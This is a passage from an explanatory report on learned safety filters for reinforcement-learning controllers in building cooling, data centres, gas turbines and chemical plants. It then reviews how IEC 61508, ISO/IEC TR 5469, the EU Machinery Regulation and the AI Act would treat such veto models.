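Luo and colleagues adapted the method to two sites with the building-controls company Trane. One was a chiller plant that served several buildings on a university campus. The other was a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each command contained 12 values, including the temperature of the chilled water and the number of pumps to run. The controller worked as follows:

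1. It generated up to 100,000 possible commands that obeyed 59 fixed constraints.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use for each command. They also predicted the highest or lowest value that each of 24 measured quantities, such as water temperature, would reach in the next 15 minutes.
3. The controller discarded every command that the networks expected to break a limit on one of these quantities.
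4. It usually sent the remaining command with the best energy score. One time in 20, it chose a promising but less certain command to collect new data.
5. The building management system ran its own safety checks and could change the command before it reached the equipment.

The third step is a learned veto. For an upper limit *u*, a command passes only if

*μ* + *σ* ≤ *u*

where *μ* is the average of the ten predictions and *σ* is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they disagree. Suppose the water must not exceed 45°F. If the average prediction is 44.4°F and the standard deviation is 0.4, the sum is 44.8 and the command passes. If the standard deviation is 0.8, the sum is 45.2 and the controller discards the command, even though the average prediction is the same.

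This filter is part of the controller, unlike a separate veto model. The same networks predict both violations and energy use, and they learn both from the same records. An error in those records can therefore make a command look both energy-efficient and safe.

A miss rate measured on randomly chosen commands can also make such a filter look much safer than it is, because the controller searches so many commands and sends the one with the best score. Suppose 50,000 of the 100,000 commands are unsafe and the filter misses only one unsafe command in 10,000. Five unsafe commands still get through. Cooling less generally takes less energy, so one of those five may well have the best score, and the controller will then send it.

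If no command passed the filters, or the learned controller broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, the building's old rule-based controller took over. Trane and the developers could also disconnect the learned controller by hand. Trane then had to flip a switch to let it resume.

The filters sometimes left no commands because the limits contradicted each other. The site managers could easily recognise a violation, but they had never needed to write down all their limits. Luo and colleagues also compared the learned controller's choices with the old controller's. Several times, they found the old controller using commands that the limits forbade for the new one, so they worked with Trane to relax those limits. Engineers could look for a veto model's false rejections in the same way, by testing it on commands from a controller they already trust.

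### What the building trials measured

At each site, the learned and old controllers alternated daily for three months. The team left out the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site. Both controllers occasionally broke the limits, at about the same rate. The team had tuned the old controller beforehand, so the comparison was fairly demanding.

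This is better evidence than a comparison with past operation, although the developers took the measurements themselves. It is stronger evidence that the system saves energy than that the learned filter works, because the team never ran the controller without the filter, so nobody knows how many violations it prevented.

The trials also took place mainly between the hot and cold seasons. The savings were smallest in hot weather with a high load, because the equipment was close to full capacity. Such conditions probably leave the least room for mistakes, so a trial through a whole summer would be a harder test of the filter. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* classifies the work as two field experiments, not a lasting deployment.

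*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* describes another building, a 15,000-square-metre commercial property in Northern Europe. Learned controllers took over its heating and cooling in 2020, after training on a simulated copy. The training used Lagrangian relaxation, a method that penalises a controller for breaking limits and adjusts the penalties during training. This makes the controllers less likely to propose bad commands, but it doesn't block any they still propose.

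### A model that ignored the command

Luo and colleagues had less than a year of records from the old controllers at the university and commercial sites. Those controllers followed fixed rules, so many of their commands hardly ever changed. Networks trained on the records often learned to predict the outcome from the state without using the command. Their prediction error was still low, because the commands in the test data hardly changed either.

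A veto model with this fault would be useless because it would give harmless and dangerous commands the same score in any given state. Ordinary accuracy tests might not reveal the problem.

The team found what a network had failed to learn by changing one part of a command and seeing whether the prediction changed. For example, two chillers use more energy than one when a building needs little cooling, but less when it needs a lot. If a network predicted the same energy use for one chiller and two, it hadn't learned this. The team collected a few dozen such relationships from experts and past data, and turned them into automatic tests. It then relied mainly on these tests, rather than the ordinary prediction error, to decide whether to install a new model.

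Two changes improved the networks. The team reduced the number of sensor readings from 176 to 50 and gave each group of predictions only the relevant inputs. They also stopped training on data from the old controllers, although they had about ten times as much of it, and used only data from the learned controller, which had tried more varied commands.

The learned controller also learned to compensate for a badly calibrated sensor. One chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the main thermometer, to which the 45°F limit applied. The controller set the chiller to 47°F, and the main thermometer then read 45°F. This saved energy without breaking the limit. But if a technician recalibrated the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would make the water 2°F too warm until the controller adapted. The networks were retrained every day on all the data so far, so one new day of data might change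 them little. Checking the main thermometer's reading against the limit would detect this problem, but not an error in the main thermometer.

### Server rooms without a separate checker

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a controller that sent commands directly to the cooling units. They describe no separate component that could have rejected a command. The trials ran in 2024 in two server rooms in China that host a large video-sharing website. Each room has 10 or 11 cooling units, and the controller sets the fan speed and cold-water valve opening of each unit under its control.

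The controller learned from logs of the conventional controllers, a method called offline reinforcement learning. The logs held about 180,000 records over 20 months from one room and about 140,000 over 15 months from the other. This method avoids dangerous experiments on the rooms, but the logs cover only a narrow range of commands, so the controller may misjudge commands outside that range.

Training therefore kept the commands close to those in the logs. It also used a model of heat flow that had to be consistent when run forwards and backwards in time. For each temperature sensor in the aisles that supply cold air to the servers, the controller received a penalty proportional to

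ln(1 + e<sup>*T* − *ρ*</sup>)

where *T* is the temperature and *ρ* is the limit. With a limit of 25°C, this comes to 0.31 at 24°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 1.31 at 26°C. The penalty rises smoothly through the limit, so it discourages high temperatures but doesn't forbid them.

The system also averaged the controller's latest five outputs before sending a command, so a single strange output had only a fifth of its normal effect. Averaging protects against a brief error but not a lasting one, and it delays justified changes. With a command every five minutes, a sudden change in the controller's output would take 20 minutes to have its full effect.

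The data centre's operator was also cautious, allowing the controller to run only four units in each room at first, then six and finally all of them. In the early stages, the remaining units kept their conventional controllers, which could partly compensate for a mistake.

Zhan and colleagues report energy savings of 14–21% and no temperature violations in over 2,000 hours. The savings figures cover only the cooling units in the rooms, but the team saw no noticeable effect on the chillers and pumps that supply them. In one room, the units' energy use fell from about 4.4% of the servers' energy use to 3.4%. The evaluation wasn't independent, because some members of the team worked for Global Data Solutions, which also funded the research.

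Two thousand hours is about 83 days. If each day counts as one trial, then after 83 days without a violation the true rate could still be as high as one day in 28, at 95% confidence. The 24,000 or so individual commands are too closely related to count as separate trials.

The team also compared several controllers on a small test rig with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22°C. Each ran for six hours at each of three loads. Two of the other learned controllers saved energy but often let the air get too warm, while the team's own controller stayed within the limit. The success in the production data centre therefore shows only that one carefully trained controller stayed within its limit during the trials, not that learned cooling controllers in general are safe without a checker.

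### Using physics to check cooling commands

A checker can use physics to predict the effects of commands that appear rarely or never in the logs. Suppose a server room gives off 600 kilowatts of heat and its fans move 50 cubic metres of air a second. By conservation of energy, the air warms by about 10°C as it passes through the servers. A command that cut the flow to 40 cubic metres a second would raise this to about 12.5°C once the temperatures settled.

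*Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) recommends using known physics to supervise a controller's exploration so that it breaks fewer safety limits while learning. Ruihang Wang and colleagues worked on the same idea in *Toward physics-guided safe deep reinforcement learning for green data center cooling control* (2022), but Zhan and colleagues list that work among studies that trained and tested their controllers only in simulation. Dalal and colleagues also had data-centre cooling in mind for their one-step correction of commands, which they tested in simulation.

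*Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) argues that controllers whose workings nobody can inspect are difficult to deploy in critical infrastructure. It describes recent designs that use explicit limits, remove unsuitable commands beforehand and check that predictions move in a physically sensible direction. For example, opening a cold-water valve should not raise the predicted room temperature. This check can reveal that a model has learned a misleading correlation from its logs, but it won't catch an error in the size of an effect, such as predicting 1°C of cooling where the real effect is 0.2°C.

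### The simulated gas turbine

The closest match to a learned veto in heavy industry is still a simulation. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, tested the safety function and backup policy that Siemens also patented. Their simulated gas turbine has a fuel level *f* between 0 and 1 and an amount of humming *h* in the combustion chamber. Each command raises the fuel by 0.05, lowers it by 0.05 or leaves it alone. If *f*′ is the new fuel level, the new amount of humming is

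*h*′ = max(2*f*′*h*, *f*′/5)

Above a fuel level of 0.5, the humming therefore grows at every step. The reward is

*r* = 4*f*′² − ((*h*′ − *f*′/5)/5)²

so more fuel increases the reward and more humming reduces it. A reward below −1 counts as damage.

Suppose the fuel level is 0.9 and the humming is 1. The reward in this state is about 3.2, close to the highest possible, so a limit on the current reward would allow it. But it is already too late to save the turbine. Even if the controller lowers the fuel at every step, the humming grows by a factor of 1.7, then 1.6, then 1.5 and so on. By the sixth step, it has reached 8.9 and the reward has fallen to about −1.7. Hans and colleagues call such a state supercritical, meaning that no controller can guarantee to avoid damage from there.

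The safety function can reject the earlier command because it estimates the lowest reward that will follow if the backup policy takes over. The team tried two backup policies. One was a rule that raised the fuel if it was 0.4 or below and lowered it otherwise. The other was learned from 324 recorded steps of a teacher's operation.

Neither experiment caused any damage, and both explored large parts of the safe area. The data were good enough to train optimal or near-optimal controllers. With the learned backup policy, however, the safety function rejected commands unnecessarily early, and the experiment explored less. Because the teacher's record was short, the policy was worse at recovering from trouble, and commands that would have been safe with a better backup became unsafe. Improving the backup can therefore give the primary controller more freedom without changing how the veto works.

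A real turbine has far more variables and behaves partly at random. Hans and colleagues list both as open problems, along with estimating the safety function's error, and say they aim to try the method on a real plant. *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* addresses a related task, collecting measurements from engines and gas turbines without entering dangerous conditions. Its method uses a learned classifier to tell safe regions from unsafe ones, which makes it a veto on experiments rather than on a working controller's commands.

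### Chemical and gas plants

Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, has a learned controller in routine use at an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi. The plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, and uses a distillation column to separate it from substances with similar boiling points. Two valves have to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional control systems couldn't do this well enough, so operators used to set the valves by hand.

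The learned controller was trained in a simulator of the plant. Operators then entered its proposed commands themselves, so they could reject any that looked wrong. In January and February 2022, the controller operated the valves directly for 35 days. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the field test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and lasted almost a year, and that ENEOS Materials then formally adopted the system. The company says the system used 40% less steam than manual control, with no problems in summer or winter.

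In an interview in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant's staff say they weren't worried about the AI because the plant has safety instruments and they can switch back to normal control. Neither of Yokogawa's accounts mentions a learned model that checks the AI's commands.

During the 35-day trial, operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they should stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. This is a weakness of relying on a person to veto commands, because an unfamiliar command may be either a mistake or an improvement. If the operators had stopped the controller whenever it surprised them, they might have lost much of the benefit. They have since become comfortable with it, which makes them less likely to reject good commands but could also make them slower to intervene when something is wrong.

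Yokogawa's two accounts also seem to disagree about whether the AI model changed after a plant shutdown. In the 2023 announcement, Yokogawa cited as evidence of robustness that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. The later account describes a new version of the model that started work after the 2022 shutdown. The accounts may refer to different shutdowns or use "model" in different senses. If Yokogawa had to revise the controller after the plant changed, a veto model might need revising too.

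In a newer installation, several learned controllers run the process that removes acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa trained them in a simulator and then introduced them in three phases, according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025). Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that Yokogawa connected them to its existing control system to use the plant's safety functions, and that a detailed evaluation was still under way.

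Petroleum Australia's *Yokogawa implements AI agents at Aramco’s Fadhili Gas Plant* reports initial savings of 10–15% in steam and in amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases. Cook (2025) adds a saving of about 5% in electricity. The four reports share so much of their wording that they probably all rely on the same announcement, so they don't confirm each other.

### How often the last check is a learned model

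| System | Status | Learned check on commands | Last safeguard described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data centres | In operation from 2018 | Confidence estimate within the controller | Local limits, with operator override |
| University and commercial sites | Two three-month trials | Predicted violations within the controller | Building management system's safety checks |
| Data centre in China | Over 2,000 hours of trials | None described | No separate checker described |
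| ENEOS Materials distillation column | Routine use | None described | Operators and plant safety instruments |
| Fadhili gas plant | In operation, under evaluation | None described | Existing plant safety functions |
| Gas turbine | Simulation | Safety function | Safety function |

None of the five real installations in the table relied on a learned model for the last check. Two used learned predictions to reject commands at an earlier stage, but those predictions came from inside the controller. A learned safety function made the final decision only in the simulated turbine.

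None of the published accounts describes a company trying a learned veto as the last check and then abandoning it, so they don't show that learned vetoes have failed in industry. Engineers had less need for one in these systems because they could state the main limits as temperatures or liquid levels, and could usually return control to a conventional system or an operator. In an HCCI engine, there is no simple way to describe which commands are safe, and no time for anyone to step in.

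Five installations are a small and selective sample. Companies have more reason to announce a 40% saving than to report that staff switched off the AI after a week, so the published savings, even if accurate, probably come from the more successful projects. Companies may also keep the details of their safeguards secret, so some plants may already use undisclosed veto models.

None of these accounts, even those of successful projects, gives the numbers that matter most for judging a checker: how many commands it rejected, what share of those rejections were justified, and how many hours the fallback was in charge. Without those numbers, a true claim of safe operation can still mislead. For example, if a controller runs for 900 hours without a violation but hands over to the old system for the 100 hottest hours of the season, its operator could truthfully report no violations under AI control,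 even though the AI was not in control when a violation was most likely.

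## What safety standards and law require

Engineers have to show that a veto model is reliable enough for the harm it is supposed to prevent before it can be a plant's last line of protection, even if it tests well. The discipline that deals with this is called functional safety. Its central standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems in any industry. Committees have derived more specific standards from it, such as those for road vehicles.

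### Integrity levels

In IEC 61508, a safety function puts or keeps a machine in a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. A typical example is a trip that cuts the fuel when a boiler's pressure gets too high. Engineers work out how reliable the trip must be by comparing how often the event would happen without it to the highest frequency they can tolerate.

Suppose a boiler would burst once in 10 years without the trip, and the owner can tolerate once in 5,000 years. The trip may then fail at most one time in 500 when the boiler needs it. The standard groups such requirements into four safety integrity levels, or SILs:

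| Level | Function needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Function needed more often: one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

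The boiler's trip therefore needs SIL 2. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of US experts, gives traffic lights as an example of a system that could need SIL 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls as one that would need SIL 4.

Which column applies to a veto model depends on how often the controller gets into a dangerous situation. Suppose this happens ten times a year and the model misses 1% of those episodes. A 1% chance of failure would meet SIL 1 in the left-hand column, but ten episodes a year put the model in the right-hand column. It misses one episode every ten years on average, or one every 87,600 hours, which falls just short of SIL 1 if every miss counts as a dangerous failure.

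A low measured miss rate alone doesn't qualify a veto model for an integrity level. IEC 61508's failure-rate targets apply most naturally to hardware that breaks at random, whereas software fails because of design faults. The standard deals with design faults mainly through rules for how engineers specify, write, test and change the software, and these rules are stricter at higher integrity levels.

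### When a veto model becomes a safety function

Whether a veto model is a safety function depends on what the plant relies on it to do, not how it works. It needs a safety integrity level if the plant's risk calculation includes it as protection against injuries. IEC 61508 doesn't apply if the model only stops a controller from wasting fuel, because a failure would only cost money. The same test applies to a model called a "guardrail", a type of system that the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York describes as a growing trend in discussions of AI risk.

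One way to tell whether a plant relies on a veto model for safety is to remove the model from the risk calculation and see whether the remaining risk is still tolerable. Suppose the boiler has a conventional trip that fails one time in 500, and it gets a learned controller that would drive it towards bursting twice a year instead of once in 10 years. Without the veto model, the boiler would burst about once in 250 years. A veto model that prevented 95% of these episodes would restore the rate to once in 5,000 years. The plant would depend on the veto model for most of its safety margin, even if the owner described it as an optional extra.

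Damage to the machine itself is a borderline case. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, which gives the draft scope of the standard's next edition, mainly covers harm to people and the environment, but allows engineers to use the same methods to protect equipment. If a missed hazard breaks the Aachen engine in a closed test cell, the loss is mostly financial, but the same missed hazard is a safety failure if a similar engine breaks next to a mechanic.

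An extra layer can also become essential when it permits work that would otherwise not be allowed. *AI-Driven Safety Systems* (Di Paco, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that supervises a lathe and a small robot. Radio tags and cameras locate people and guards, a learned model recognises the operators in the images, and written rules determine whether to raise an alarm or stop the machines. The ordinary safety systems stay in place, but the robot may work alongside people only while the prototype is running, so in that mode people depend on it.

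Di Paco and colleagues also argue that using two kinds of sensor improves the detection of both safe and unsafe states. Whether it does depends on how the system combines their outputs. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe situations, independently of the other. If either sensor can stop the machine, the miss rate falls to 0.01%, but false alarms rise to about 2%. If the machine stops only when both sensors detect a hazard, false alarms fall to 0.01%, but the miss rate rises to about 2%.

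### What IEC 61508 contains about AI

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and contains very little about AI. One table of software techniques includes using AI to correct faults, with no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and a rating of "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. Engineers may still use a technique with that rating if they justify it, and the entry doesn't quite describe a veto model that blocks commands.

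The rest of the software part is the larger obstacle, because it assumes that people write a specification, turn it into a design and then into code, and check each step against the one before. Nobody writes down the rule a trained network follows, so there is nothing to check the network against. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, concludes that developers will have to use "alternative safety arguments" instead. The IET recommends a precautionary approach where the consequences could be severe, and warns that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

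The 61508 Association expects the third edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). IEC registered the final text of the software part in June 2026, and its *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists 13 November 2026 as the closing date for the vote on the general part.

The draft scope of the general part sorts AI into classes. The standard will apply to class I, which engineers can develop using existing methods, and to class II only together with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. The general part doesn't extend this to class III, for which no adequate methods are known. The wording is less clear in the software part, where BSI's draft scope names all three classes. Engineers can assign an integrity level to the hardware that runs a model of any class, but a SIL 3 rating for the processor doesn't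 measure the quality of the veto model it runs.

IEC has made two other changes that are relevant to learned checkers. It has added requirements on common-cause failures to the hardware part, and it has rewritten the guidance on "proven in use", the argument that a component is reliable enough because it has a long service record. That argument is attractive for a learned model whose workings nobody can inspect, but it applies only if the model and its conditions of use stay much the same.

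### TR 5469: classes and usage levels

The classes come from a technical report known as TR 5469, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024). It offers guidance and contains no binding requirements. Engineers place an AI component on two scales, one for the technology and one for its use. The technology scale has three classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the component using existing functional safety standards.
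- **Class II:** existing standards don't fully cover the component, but engineers can identify other methods that give it the properties it needs.
- **Class III:** no known set of methods reduces the risk enough.

The boundary between class I and class II depends partly on how well people understand the machine. ISO/IEC consider compliance demonstrable where a known scientific relationship connects a model's inputs and outputs, and hard to demonstrate where the physics is too complex for a scientific model to exist. A small network that reproduces a braking-distance formula could plausibly belong to class I if a solver has checked it over its whole range. A veto model for an HCCI engine would be class II at best, because it is learned from records to make up for the lack of a good combustion model.

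The second scale describes what the component does. The examples in the last column are illustrations, not taken from TR 5469:

| Level | Role of the AI component | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, where it can make automatic decisions | Veto model relied on to block dangerous fuel commands |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, without automatic decisions | Model that reports drift in a trip's pressure sensor |
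| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Program that learns fixed limits for a conventional trip |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't | Program that helps to design an operator's warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it | Veto model that reduces how often a trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Fan-speed optimiser isolated from the safety system |

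The same veto model can therefore be at level A1 in one plant and level C in another. ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, as a veto in front of a trip does. ISO/IEC also includes in level C techniques that clearly reduce risk further and whose failure isn't critical to keeping the risk acceptable. A designer could easily mistake the learned boiler controller's veto model for level C, but without it the boiler would burst twenty times as often as the owner can tolerate.

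TR 5469 covers both ways of pairing a learned component with a conventional one. When a conventional component supervises a learned controller, it can keep the controller within fixed limits, or detect a problem and switch to something else, as in the Simplex architecture. The supervisor carries the safety function, and engineers can develop it in the usual way. The learned controller belongs at level C, or at level D if engineers can isolate it well enough.

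When the learned component is the supervisor and people's safety depends on it, it moves to level A1, and the evidence has to cover the learned model itself. TR 5469 discusses measures for such components, including redundancy, diversity and statistical evaluation, but it doesn't specify what evidence would be enough for SIL 1 or SIL 2. Nemko Digital, part of a certification company, lists the lack of numerical links to integrity levels as one of the report's limitations.

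ISO/IEC also warn that a model that keeps learning in service gradually drifts from the behaviour engineers tested. A veto model that updates itself every night would therefore undermine its own safety case.

### Criticism and a successor

Ladkin (2024) argues in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that TR 5469 doesn't fit learned controllers. TR 5469 describes an AI component as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that queries the model, for example to make a prediction. The algorithm resembles an ordinary software library, so engineers can often handle it with existing methods. Ladkin contrasts this with the adaptive flight controls that NASA tested from the 1990s, in which a neural network helped to fly a damaged aircraft. Unlike a software library, that network issued commands to the control surfaces and engines, and a wrong command could directly cause harm.

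Ladkin's criticism of the description is fair, but he acknowledges that a prediction is only one example of an output. The advice on supervising a learned component doesn't seem to depend on the description. Ladkin places any safety function for such a controller between the controller and the actuators, where a veto model sits. He would require an adaptive controller to be accurate on every input within its operating range. A learned veto that had to meet the same standard would be as hard to approve as the controller.

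He also points out that courts and other outsiders treat such guidance as evidence of good professional practice. After an accident, a manufacturer that ignored TR 5469 might therefore have to explain why, even though it is not compulsory.

Its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part again covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. ISO/IEC registered the first part as a project in May 2024. The third part, which will give examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed a round of comments in April 2026. If the new IEC 61508 is published before TS 22440, it will refer developers of class II components to an unfinished document.

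### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers products such as compressors and generator sets, while ships and ordinary cars fall under other laws. Di Paco and colleagues see it as an opportunity for AI because it has provisions for safety functions that use AI.

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but for six categories of product they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. Another is machinery with such a system built in, for which the notified body assesses only that system.

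A veto model that keeps learning on the machine clearly belongs in this category if people's safety depends on it. A model frozen after training is a less certain case, because the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". In ordinary English, a frozen model doesn't evolve, since it always gives the same output for the same input. But the Regulation's recitals justify outside assessment partly by these components' opacity and dependence on data, and a frozen network is as opaque and as dependent on its training data as one that keeps learning.

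The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" is probably the better reading, since the legislators could have written "machine learning" without adding that term. But a manufacturer that relies on this reading takes a risk until authorities or courts settle the question. Freezing the model also doesn't remove the manufacturer's other duties, such as showing that the safety function works. An owner who later retrains the model in a way the manufacturer didn't plan for could be making a substantial modification, and would then take on the manufacturer's obligations.

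### The AI Act and the 2026 Omnibus

Under the EU AI Act's own definition, in the text adopted in 2024, a safety component is one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The second criterion could cover a veto model sold only to protect an expensive engine. A veto model that only saves fuel would meet neither criterion, provided its failure couldn't endanger people or property.

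Being a safety component doesn't by itself make a model "high-risk", the category with the heaviest duties, which include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The 2024 text has two routes into that category that matter for industrial machinery:

- The model is a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment under a listed product law. Machinery law is on the list, so the meaning of "self-evolving" can decide this question too.
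- The model is a safety component in the running of critical infrastructure, such as electricity, gas or water supply or critical digital infrastructure. This route doesn't depend on whether the model is frozen, so it could include a veto model that protects the cooling of a major data centre.

If a machine runs too fast for anyone to review each command, human overseers would have to monitor the veto model's overall behaviour and be able to switch to a conventional controller.

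The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving safety components therefore apply about a year and a half before the AI Act's duties for products. The European Commission had also proposed changes to how the AI Act interacts with product laws, so manufacturers should work from the amended text, not the 2024 one.

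### Government guidance for plants

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance on using AI in the computers and networks that run physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for decisions and to make sure a plant can fail safely when its AI doesn't work. They also warn against letting AI such as large language models make safety decisions.

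The warning doesn't apply directly to a veto model with a dozen numerical inputs, which is far easier to test than a language model. The concern about security still applies, because if an attacker tampers with the records used to retrain a veto model, the machine's behaviour may not reveal it until the controller proposes a dangerous command.

### Conventional protection or statistical evidence

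Engineers disagree about whether a learned veto could ever perform a safety function itself. Many would accept one only on top of an independent, conventional layer that keeps people safe if the veto fails. Winther and Fredriksen take this position, and the National Academies provide some of the best arguments for it. An error rate of 5% is considered excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition test, but critical systems may need failure rates below one in a billion. The National Academies call this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

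That comparison exaggerates the problem for a veto model because it sets errors per photograph against the most demanding level of industrial safety, and many machines need only SIL 1 or SIL 2. The National Academies' other argument is harder to answer. Mathematical guarantees about a learned model's errors rest on assumptions that don't hold in practice, and the model is poor at detecting inputs outside its training data. A test result may therefore be accurate for the test conditions but not for the conditions in which an accident happens. A pressure trip with a fixed limit doesn't have this weakness.

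The other group, which includes Kaczmarek, would judge a monitor by its measured error rates. Collecting enough evidence is feasible for the lower integrity levels. If a veto model is needed at most once a year, about 30 unrelated dangerous episodes without a miss would support SIL 1 at 95% confidence, and about 300 would support SIL 2. If the model is needed more often, supporting SIL 1 at the same confidence takes about 300,000 operating hours without a dangerous failure. That is 34 years for one machine, or about four months for a fleet of 100. SIL 3 would take the same fleet more than 30 years.

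Supporters of this approach can also point out that nobody measures the failure rate of most conventional safety software. Its integrity level is based largely on the belief that careful methods leave few faults. Some machines also have no conventional rule that could replace a learned veto. Without one, an HCCI engine could have no protection against the first bad cycle.

Both camps accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether the episodes in a test resemble those the machine will encounter later. Ladkin describes using statistical methods to evaluate safety software as controversial, and a learned veto makes the problem worse because its miss rate can change whenever engineers retrain the controller. A fleet's 300,000 hours count as evidence only if every machine runs the same versions of both models in similar conditions. The statistical case is therefore most credible at SIL 1 when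 both models are frozen, and it becomes very weak by SIL 3.

A conventional safety layer can protect people without judging the controller's commands. IEC 61508 puts inherently safe design first and guards and protective devices second. For example, a strong enclosure around an HCCI engine, with an interlock that stops the engine when someone opens the door, protects people from a broken part without modelling combustion. The learned veto then has to protect only the engine, and the owner can decide how many broken engines are acceptable.
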